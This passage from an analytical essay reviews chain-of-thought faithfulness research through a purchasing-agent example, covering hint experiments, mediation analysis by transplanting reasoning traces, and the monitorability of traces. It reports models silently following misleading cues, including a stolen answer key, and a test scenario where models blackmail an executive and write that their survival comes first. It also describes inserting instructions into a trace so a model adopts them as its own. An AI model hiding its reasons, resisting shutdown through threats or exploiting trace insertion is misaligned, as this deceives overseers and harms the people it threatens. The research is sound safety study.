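To find the part that the text carries, an experimenter takes traces that the model wrote with *X* in the prompt and places them after a prompt without *X*. Write *p*(*i*, *j*) for the probability of choosing B when the final prompt is of kind *i* and the trace comes from a prompt of kind *j*, where 1 means that the note is present and 0 that it is absent. This is an average over the traces the model might write:

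*p*(*i*, *j*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> P(*t* | *j*) × P(*A* = B | *i*, *t*).

The total effect is then *p*(1, 1) − *p*(0, 0), and the part carried by the text, called the indirect effect, is *p*(0, 1) − *p*(0, 0).

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses B in 10 per cent of runs without the director's note and in 60 per cent with it. When the experimenter takes reasoning traces written with the note and inserts them into a prompt without it, the agent chooses B in 50 per cent of runs. The total effect of the note is 50 percentage points, and the text of the traces alone produces 40 of them, even if it never mentions the director.

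The other 10 points are what the note adds when the trace was already written with the note present. The direct effect, *p*(1, 0) − *p*(0, 0), is instead what the note adds when the trace was written without it. Suppose *p*(1, 0) is 15 per cent. The direct effect is then 5 points, which with the indirect effect of 40 makes 45 rather than the total of 50, because 5 points appear only when the note and its trace occur together. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) shows that the two effects do add up to the total in linear models, but there is no reason to expect a language model to be linear. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) measures the indirect effect with the influence present throughout, which here gives 60 − 15 = 45 points. Adding the direct effect of 5 gives 50. Both 40 and 45 are correct, but they answer slightly different questions. The lower figure is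 for a model that has never seen the note, which is closer to what people mean when they ask what the words do alone.

The gap can be much larger. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect, because it does nothing if his aspirin intake stays at zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the drug has no indirect effect either, yet it cures him. Similarly, a note might lead the purchasing agent to write that the suppliers are about equal, and the agent might choose B only if it sees both that sentence and the note. The text would then carry none of the effect by the first measure, even though the effect depends on the text.

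In medicine these quantities are hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. With a language model, an experimenter can save the trace and paste it after a different prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies Pearl's formulas in this way and finds that traces can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a related transplant to study decisions about blackmail and whistleblowing. In those tests, sentences that the model would not plausibly have written at that point had smaller and less stable effects than sentences it would have. A model would not plausibly discuss "the director's note" after a prompt containing no note, so transplants are probably least reliable when the trace discloses the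 influence.

### Traces that state their conclusion

Suppose the trace written under the note ends with "so I will order from B". If that trace is placed after a prompt without the note, its last sentence will probably lead the model to choose B, whatever comes before it. A model could therefore choose B as soon as it reads the note, write one line announcing B, and still show almost complete mediation. If that counts as passing through the reasoning, almost any influence will qualify, and the steering in Case 3 could easily qualify too.

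An experimenter can guard against this by cutting the trace before the conclusion and letting the model continue without the note. If the agent then chose B in 20 per cent of runs rather than 50, the reasoning before the conclusion would account for 10 of the 40 points and the conclusion for the other 30. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies what happens when one model receives another's trace, likewise records where the trace first states the correct answer. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), researchers removed every sentence that declared an answer and then gave the rest of the trace to a model. Accuracy fell little or not at all, so we can't assume that a trace contributes only a conclusion to copy.

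Removing the conclusion doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may commit to an answer long before stating it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point of commitment by cutting the trace after each sentence and forcing the model to answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when they stated it in the trace. The two often differed, most commonly because the trace continued after the model had committed.

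Later text of this kind may look like deliberation about B without changing anything in the original run. In a transplant, the same text could still push a fresh run towards B, and the experimenter would then credit it with an effect it didn't originally have. A large direct effect would be a warning sign. If the model would have chosen B with or without the altered trace, the direct and indirect effects can add up to more than the total effect.

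### Text and activations are not rival routes

A rule that accepts influences working through the text and rejects those working through the activations is hard to apply, because the model computes every token of the trace from activations, and each token produces new activations when the model reads it. Levy and colleagues compare this to someone solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to the board each time. Only the board carries over from one interval to the next, but all the thinking happens between writing one word and writing the next.

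*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the written trace at some point, because the trace is the only way for information to get from a later layer of the network back to an earlier one. The director's note would therefore change some activations, which change a word, which changes further activations, and so on until the model places the order.

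A steering vector enters this sequence at the activations and can follow the same path from there. To measure how much of its effect passes through the text, an experimenter could have the model write a trace with the vector on, then turn the vector off, have the model reread the trace from the start, and count how often it chooses B. The equivalent test for fine-tuning would be to give the fine-tuned model's trace to the original model.

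Some researchers transplant activations rather than words, which answers a different question. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replace the activations at the trace's token positions with activations from a run without a trace. They measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls, and compare this with the fall after the same replacement at random positions elsewhere. If *d* is the first fall and *c* the second, their index is roughly (*d* − *c*) / (*d* + *c*), with a minimum of zero, and they define "bypass" as one minus the index. They warn that a high bypass score needn't mean the model ignored its trace, since an early layer may already have copied the relevant information to other positions.

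The activations in a reasoning trace can also carry different information from its words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites work by Mehrafarin and colleagues in which the right answer could be recovered from a trace's activations even though the trace ended in a wrong one.

### Which account of manipulation each reading serves

Disclosure fits the account of manipulation as hidden influence, with a mention in the trace standing in for awareness. A mention isn't a very good substitute, because it mainly helps whoever reads the trace. Zaman and Srivastava make a similar distinction when they say that counting mentions is a useful way to measure reporting, but not faithfulness.

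Weighing fits the accounts on which manipulation interferes with how the target responds to reasons, such as Hanna's and Renzo's. It also best supports the proposal's first premise, because a model that weighs an influence properly has used whatever capacity to reason it has. But these accounts also concern what the manipulator intends, and weighing describes only what the target does.

Mediation comes closest to the literal idea that manipulation bypasses deliberation, but an influence can work through someone's deliberation without giving them anything to deliberate about. If a subliminal message made people think about how refreshing a Coke would be, and they bought one after considering the matter, they would still have grounds for complaint, even though the message worked through their deliberation.

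In some settings the route does decide whether an influence is acceptable. Pearl's example is sex discrimination in hiring, where a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the applicant had been of the other sex and all else had been equal. The question concerns the direct effect of sex, not any effect that runs through the applicants' qualifications. This distinction makes sense because qualifications bear on who should get the job. A sentence about B's delivery times in a trace may be true and relevant, or it may be there only because somebody added a vector. To rely on mediation in the same way, a defender of the proposal would have to show that the text contains considerations relevant to the purchase and that the model responds to their strength, which amounts to requiring weighing.

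## Influences the reasoning does not mention

On the disclosure reading, an influence on a model is legitimate only if the model's trace mentions it. Researchers have run many versions of one experiment to measure how often traces mention an influence, and the rates they report for reasoning models range from 25 to 99 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they count.

### The hint experiment

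In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with an irrelevant feature that favoured one answer. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks, and that the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the order of the options.

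The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a simple account in which the question determines the trace and the trace determines the answer. The design tests this account, which is wrong if similar traces lead to different answers. But a hint that the trace doesn't mention may still have influenced the answer by changing the text of the trace.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The procedure has four steps:

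1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

Most papers call this share the faithfulness rate. Researchers usually use another language model to count the mentions, since a keyword search would miss paraphrases. Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

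The third step discards most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, and many of the traces in these cases also didn't mention the cue. If the cue had no effect, there was no influence to disclose. But the cue may have made the wrong answer more likely without changing the answer the model gave, and a single pair of runs can't show this.

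### Twelve models and six hints

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models (anyone can download their weights). He used 300 questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. For each question he picked one wrong option at random, and all six hints pointed to it. One hint moved that option to the top of the list. The rates below leave this hint out because it produced only 186 switches and added no text that the trace could mention. The other five produced 10,276 switches. The last two columns show how often each of two scoring methods found that the trace acknowledged the hint.

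| Hint | What the model reads | Switches | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word patterns plus a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor, an expert in the subject, believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag marked as the answer key contains this option | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
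| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key has revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Sonnet as judge, the models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. QwQ and OLMo-3.1, which both have 32 billion parameters, were 25 percentage points apart.

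DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of the cases where it switched its answer, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even at the higher rate, the trace didn't acknowledge the hint for about one switched answer in four.

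By Sonnet's count, models acknowledged the stolen answer key in their traces more often than any other hint. They acknowledged their own supposed earlier answer much less often, though they had little reason to hide it. If they were trying to hide misconduct, one would expect them to mention the answer key least. Concealment may still explain particular omissions, but it is a poor general explanation.

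### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The two scoring methods differ most on the professor hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, another 2026 paper, Young compares them case by case. One method searches the trace for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and sends traces without a match to a panel of three language models. The other uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. On the professor hint, the first method accepted 883 traces that the second rejected, and rejected only 2 that the second accepted. Agreement was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

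The choice of method can also change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the first method, with 98.9 per cent, and seventh under the second, with 68.3 per cent. Young doesn't claim that either method is correct and recommends that researchers report a range.

The first method probably suits the disclosure reading better, because that reading requires only a mention. Suppose a model starts its trace by noting that a professor favours B, then argues for B from the chemistry and never returns to the professor. It has disclosed the influence, but a reader can't tell whether the professor's view decided the answer. In the purchasing example, a supervisor who read "the director likes B, but let me compare prices" would at least know to ask about the director's influence. If a mention is enough, the traces disclosed the professor's opinion almost every time. Sonnet's stricter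 standard also requires the trace to report correctly what the hint did.

Weak judges are another source of error. Zaman and Srivastava checked the smaller model they had used as a judge and found that it agreed with their own labels 80 per cent of the time. But only 36 per cent of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of the traces that did. A judge can easily reach high agreement when most traces do not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main tests on traces with no hint-related words, and their findings held.

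### Who gets to read the acknowledgement

A person who uses a model often sees only its final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning trace and the answer text separately for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint. A keyword appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the trace in 55.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93 per cent of the traces contained a keyword, but none of the 819 answers did.

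Keywords are a crude measure because the list included "source", "evaluation" and "pattern", which a long trace might easily contain for other reasons. This could make traces seem to disclose more than they do. An answer may also leave out the hint just because the answer is short, although the paper's title suggests that the models are holding something back. Either way, if the purchasing agent's trace discusses the director's note but its order form doesn't, the influence is disclosed only to whoever reads the trace.

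How often a model follows a hint without mentioning it also depends on where the hint appears, which matters especially for agents. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about somebody's preference, placed either in a user's message or in a tool's output, such as a retrieved document. All 15 models silently adopted the preference more often when the cue came from a tool. Silent adoption was also more common when the model had to infer the preference, in 28 of 30 comparisons. Neither of the two prompts tested as remedies reliably removed these gaps. The evaluation took only one response per condition, so individual results are noisy, but the direction was very consistent. A purchasing agent is likely to find the director's note in a shared folder, and models more often adopt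 preferences silently from that sort of source.

### Why a trace might leave a hint out

Much of what a trace contains is there because it helps the model reach an answer. A model comparing suppliers may need to convert B's price per hundred into a price per part, and writing the figure down lets it use the figure in later steps. It may also repeat a delivery deadline from page nine of a contract, or go back to correct a mistake. Training that rewards right answers will tend to favour sentences like these. A note that the director likes B requires no working out, and repeating it does little to help with the choice. The model might mention the note if it was about to choose A and the note made it reconsider. Otherwise, nothing may prompt the model to mention the note, and it can leave it out without intending to hide it.

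In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommends thinking of the trace as a scratchpad rather than as a narrative of everything the model did. On this account, writing about a clue wastes tokens if the model can use it in a single pass through the network, but if using the clue takes several steps, those steps should appear in the trace.

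To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, with mathematics problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then answered correctly after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer. Others took work to use, such as an email explaining that the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without a trace, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is relaxed, because a trace that shows the clue's arithmetic passes even if the model writes that it saw the numbers in a dream. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models often failed, even with complex clues.

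METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the first model's trace and its answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that hadn't. Even when the clues were the simplest, it identified about 99 per cent of the runs that had used them.

These figures are impressive, but the purchasing agent is a harder case. METR chose problems that the models couldn't solve, so a right answer without a derivation stood out. When both suppliers are adequate, there are good arguments for each, and a trace that favours B because of the director's note might look just like one that favours B because of its price. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

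The functional account may also overestimate how often models leave influences unmentioned. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with cues that required different amounts of written working. Models rarely followed a difficult cue without mentioning it, as the account predicts, but they also tended to discuss cues they could have followed silently. The paper conjectures that later stages of training may have entrenched this habit, and warns that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads the traces. How much a trace discloses therefore depends partly on training, so it is odd to make the legitimacy of somebody else's influence depend on it.

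### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful merely because it omits a hint. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models. When the models switched their answers after being given a hint, at least 80 per cent of the traces failed to mention it. They then ran two other tests on those traces. In the first, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. In the second, they trained the model to forget a single step of its trace, then checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a trace. For one of the models, at least half the eligible traces contained a step that, when forgotten, changed that answer.

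They conclude that many such traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't report everything in a computation spread across a whole network, and it may leave out the hint. Their tests show that many of these traces, or steps in them, affected the answer. But a trace can affect the answer and still mislead its reader about why the model chose it.

They also argue that if a model leaves out the hint because the trace is a compressed report, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention it. With *n* switched answers, of which *c* have traces that mention the hint, this is

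1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For the professor hint, the model Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90 per cent at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50. For hints in metadata or visual markings, extra attempts hardly helped.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the measure rises with *k* whenever any traces mention the hint. If one trace in ten did so at random, the chance of finding at least one among 16 would be 81 per cent. If one in a thousand did, it would be under 2 per cent, and the curve would look flat. The curves might therefore differ only because the rates of mention differ. Chen and colleagues also found, according to Young, that traces which omitted the hint were longer than those which mentioned it, which is hard to explain by a shortage of space. A supervisor normally reads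 one trace, so a mention in another attempt does not help her.

Barez and colleagues set a higher standard. They call a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion depends on them, and the trace discloses all the relevant causes. They don't require it to match the internal computation step for step. In one of their examples, a model adds up the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, after a note in the prompt says the total is 32. If the model writes 32 without mentioning the note, a reader will see an arithmetic error but not its source. The trace has left out the note, whether one calls it incomplete or unfaithful. Their 2026 revision still recommends using traces for communication and monitoring, so the two sides disagree less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest.

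Making models mention cues more often is not a simple remedy. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports an attempt to do this by steering, and warns that a vector meant to make a model more open may instead nudge it to consider that particular cue. Since the cues in the test pointed to wrong answers, this could make the model reason worse. A rule that required disclosure might likewise strengthen the influence it was meant to expose. Even with steering, hidden use of a cue ranged from about 19 to 77 per cent, depending on the cue.

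### People misreport their reasons too

In their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often can't say what caused their own judgements. In one study, shoppers inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position might have played a part, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation tend to give a plausible theory of why anyone would make such a choice, much as an onlooker might.

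The shoppers' case closely resembles Turpin's rearranged options, and the resemblance partly excuses the model's omission. If every influence people failed to report made their choices illegitimate, much ordinary shopping and voting would be illegitimate. The shoppers also weren't lying when they failed to mention an influence, and an omission from a model's trace is, by itself, equally poor evidence that the model is deceiving anyone.

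The comparison is less helpful to a firm that relies on the trace as a check. People know that a buyer's account of her own motives is unreliable, so firms don't usually rely on it alone. They ask buyers to declare gifts and require a second signature on large orders. A trace that is only as reliable as human introspection would need similar support, especially if thousands of firms use the same model and it leaves out the same things for all of them.

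The model could also have reported more than the shoppers could. The shoppers had no idea that position mattered, but the director's note is a sentence in the model's input, which the model can easily repeat. It is much harder for the model to know whether the note changed its output, and it may be no better at this than the shoppers were. It is therefore reasonable to expect a trace to mention the messages the model received, but much less reasonable to rely on the trace's account of how they affected the output.

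### When silence is reasonable

A professor's testimony about a question in her field is evidence because she knows the subject. People often rely on such testimony without saying so. For example, someone who gives the distance to the moon doesn't usually add that she learned it from a teacher.

Suppose that a model's own reading of a question gives option A a probability of 40 per cent, B 30, C 20 and D 10. A professor who is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, says that the answer is B. By Bayes's rule, the probability of B becomes

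(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2/3) ≈ 0.84.

The model should switch from A to B. If it had started with 95 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B, the same testimony would raise B to only about 20 per cent, and the model should stay with A. Both results hold whether or not the trace mentions the professor.

Every hint in Young's experiment pointed to a wrong option, so the professor was always wrong. A model can still reasonably believe a reliable source that happens to be mistaken. But the experiment doesn't show that the models gave the professor's hints the right weight, because it never varied how much she knew.

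The other hints should be judged differently. A model's own earlier answer adds little if it came from the same knowledge as the present one, and the order of the options normally gives no reason to prefer any of them. The stolen answer key is excellent evidence of which option is right, but a model taking a test should not use it. By Sonnet's count, this hint was acknowledged in the traces more often than any other, but acknowledging it did not make following it legitimate.

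Reasoning traces may mention helpful influences least often. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints in its traces, but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. Some of the helpful hints may have gone unmentioned because the model solved the puzzle without them. Still, if every unmentioned influence were illegitimate, a sound hint that actually helped would usually count as manipulation, which is absurd. So, on the disclosure reading, it is false that an influence must pass through the trace to be legitimate.

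Omitting an influence from the trace can still do harm, because the omission can mislead the reader. Suppose the director tells the purchasing agent that she likes B, the agent gives this some weight, as the firm's rules allow, and its trace covers only price and delivery. The director takes the recommendation as independent confirmation of her view, so she counts her own opinion twice and signs a larger contract than she would have otherwise. Nobody manipulated the agent, and it may have weighed her note well, but the firm made a worse decision because the trace left the note out. Where independence matters, the firm can have its software attach every message from an interested party to the recommendation, so that the record doesn't depend on what the model writes.

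## How much of an influence the written reasoning carries

An influence that a trace never mentions may still have worked through the trace's words, which is what the mediation reading requires. Researchers test for this by moving traces between prompts, cutting them short or altering the activations behind them. In some studies an unmentioned hint affects the answer through a long series of ordinary-looking sentences, while in others the answer hardly depends on the trace at all. The studies used very different tasks and models, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

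### Moving part of a trace

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues gave exam questions from MMLU to the model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B. The model answered each question 100 times as it stood and 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The team kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer more common by at least 10 percentage points. For each one they picked by hand a trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. They then followed four steps:

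1. Cut the trace after its first sentence.
2. Place this fragment after the same question, without the hint.
3. Let the model continue from there 100 times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

Longer fragments led the model without the hint to the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence was responsible for most of it. If the hint had acted at one point, such as when the original model first framed the question, there should have been a jump there. If the hint had made that model write something plainly illogical, the model without the hint should have rejected the fragment at once.

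The team calls this "nudged reasoning". As the model writes, it repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to go back and check, and the hint slightly biases these choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction in these models' traces, appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint.

Small biases in each sentence can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model would choose B 10 per cent of the time without the hint, and each sentence written under the hint multiplies the odds of B by 1.15. The first sentence raises the chance of B to only about 11 per cent, which no reader would notice. After 20 such sentences, the chance is about 65 per cent.

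The way the team selected traces limits what the rising count can show. All 40 traces had ended in the hinted answer, and a trace that argues for B would probably push a fresh run towards B even if the model had written it without a hint. The experiment shows that the words are enough to lead the model to the hinted answer. Measuring how much of the hint's effect passes through the text on average would require moving every trace written under the hint into a fresh run, including those that ended in other answers. The finding about "Wait" doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the full collection of traces.

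The researchers also informally asked other models to find the flaw in traces like these. Weaker models consistently found none. Stronger models could easily answer the questions on their own, but often accepted the faulty reasoning when they read it. A classifier that only counted words could tell hinted from unhinted traces with 65 to 75 per cent accuracy, partly because hinted traces contain fewer expressions of doubt. So a hint's influence may be easier to detect in the statistics of many traces than in the argument of any one.

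### How the effect divides

Zaman and Srivastava estimated how much of a hint's effect passed through reasoning traces that didn't mention the hint, and how much was direct. With the professor hint, the effect through the text was statistically significant for all three of their small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was clearly larger for Gemma-3-4B on two of the sets, while the effect through the text was larger for Llama-3-8B on two.

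The form of the hint made a more consistent difference. When a metadata tag gave the answer outright, most of the hint's effect usually bypassed the written reasoning. More of the effect passed through the reasoning when the prompt marked the right answers with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a model can adopt a stated answer immediately and justify it afterwards, whereas a subtler cue influences the model as it works through the problem.

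The text also made the other answers less likely. A purchasing agent's trace could carry the influence of the director's note in the same way, by listing one small fault after another in supplier A and hardly mentioning B.

The reasoning model Qwen-3-32B behaved differently. With the metadata hint, the indirect effect was negative on both sets of questions tested. Once the hint was removed, a trace written under it made the hinted answer less likely than the model's original trace did. If the model still gave the hinted answer while the hint was present, it did so despite what it had written. This is a much clearer case of an influence bypassing the trace than a trace that merely fails to mention the hint.

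### A name on a résumé

In a second study, Macar and colleagues tested a realistic influence, the name on a job application, instead of an artificial one like a professor's hint on an exam question. They asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, keeping the résumé the same and changing the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Reasoning traces almost never mention this kind of influence.

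The team chose eight résumés on which the model's decision varied from run to run. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name and restarted the model once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences to estimate how much each kind changed the chance of an interview. Sentences describing the candidate's earlier roles as more senior lowered that chance. More surprisingly, sentences about facts unrelated to the job, such as that the candidate spoke both English and Spanish, also lowered it.

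The candidate's name affected which sentences the model wrote. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often under a Black woman's name than under a White man's, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, whether these kinds of sentence appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision across the eight résumés.

The regression is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. It was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, and it used no resampling. The model might have written some of the favourable sentences because it was already inclined to offer an interview. But if the estimate is even roughly right, most of this bias passed through the visible reasoning.

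This is a problem for the mediation reading. In Pearl's discrimination example, effects that run through the applicants' qualifications don't count against the employer. Here the name has its effect through the model's remarks about qualifications, even though the qualifications are identical. Each remark might be true and relevant on its own, since a candidate can be too senior for a job, but it is unfair for the model to make it more often about one person than another. A rule against direct effects alone would therefore allow most of this unfairness.

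### Stated motives that do little

A trace can also emphasize a consideration that hardly affects the outcome. Macar and colleagues examined this with a fictional scenario from earlier research, in which a model handles a company's email. The model learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe it at five o'clock. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, and their traces contain lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

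The team studied four open-weight models, taking 20 traces that led to blackmail from each. A model may repeat the idea of a deleted sentence later in the trace, so the team kept resampling until the idea stayed out, and then compared the range of outcomes with and without it.

Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference. The change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero when two probability distributions are the same), was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, this would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had more effect.

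Macar and colleagues present this as a null finding. Something like self-preservation could still affect the models' behavior without depending on these sentences. But readers of the trace would naturally assume the stated motive is the real one, and as far as the test can show, they would be wrong.

### Putting words into a trace

Someone who controls the software around a model can edit its reasoning trace directly. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives, to try to discourage blackmail and, in a related scenario, whistleblowing. They wrote some sentences themselves and took others from different models or from the same model's other traces. Most insertions had little effect on the final decision.

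They then let the model propose many possible next sentences and chose one that expressed, say, doubt. This had a much larger effect than inserting a sentence, and in some cases it eliminated the behaviour. Inserted sentences made no visible difference even to the text immediately after the change in about a quarter of the blackmail cases, compared with 11 per cent for sentences the model had proposed.

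The model's resistance to the foreign sentences can't come from a memory of not having written them, because only the text carries over, as in the whiteboard comparison by Levy and colleagues. It must come from the words and how well they fit what comes before. This is a problem for the purchasing agent, because somebody who controls its software could keep resampling its next sentence until one favoured B, then do the same with the sentence after that. The finished trace would consist entirely of sentences the model might have written anyway.

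Inserted instructions can still be very effective. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list had an item that the models included more than 99 per cent of the time, such as Einstein. The researchers then began the trace with a thought that the model should leave this item out. For Einstein, the reason given was either that he was human and the model hated humans, or that pseudo-scientific groups had exploited his name.

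| Model | Lists with the expected item, no inserted thought | After the absurd reason | After the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The two sets of experiments differ in ways that probably explain the contrast. Macar and colleagues inserted general considerations into the middle of a developing plan, while Hao and colleagues put a specific instruction at the start of a low-stakes task. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, the text clearly carried the influence, but there is little sign that the models assessed the reasons, because the absurd reason worked about as well as the plausible one, or better. That comparison is imperfect, since the order was also more forceful in the absurd version.

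A small case study in the same paper suggests that an attacker who writes an instruction in the trace rather than in the prompt makes it harder for the model to treat it as somebody else's request, which it might have refused. The model treated an instruction in the user's message as something the user wanted, but when the instruction was in the trace, it wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" as though this were its own decision. When the researchers later asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave an unrelated reason.

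### Answers settled before the trace ends

A sentence of reasoning can carry an influence only if the model hasn't settled on its answer before writing that sentence. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, settled on their answers. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer at successive points in each reasoning trace. They used a probe to read the model's activations, cut the trace short to make the model answer immediately, and had another model read the trace so far and judge whether it had reached a conclusion.

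On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the reader could tell what the answer would be. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at more similar rates. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose, so a value near zero means the two rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, which is a noticeable mismatch even on the hard questions.

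On an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the model became confident of one answer, wrote at the thirty-eighth step that the question concerned Python 3, and changed its answer in the text and in its activations at about the same time.

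Even on easy questions, the traces were not all for show. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. Second thoughts and sudden realisations made up 2.0 per cent of the steps in these traces and 4.5 per cent in the others. They were thus more common when the model was less confident, although the researchers found that neither a change in confidence nor its appearance in the text consistently came first.

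Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to settle on their MMLU answers earlier. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out. If this pattern holds more widely, the trace for a given task will carry less of an influence as models improve, even if it looks the same.

This also helps reconcile the study with *Thought Branches*, which used MMLU questions too. Macar and colleagues tested a much smaller model and kept only the questions on which a hint could change its answer, so they probably selected questions it was unsure about. Boppana and colleagues used no hints, but their results suggest that a note from the director could settle an easy choice between suppliers before the trace began, and that the note would be more likely to affect a difficult choice through the text.

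### Tests of bypass

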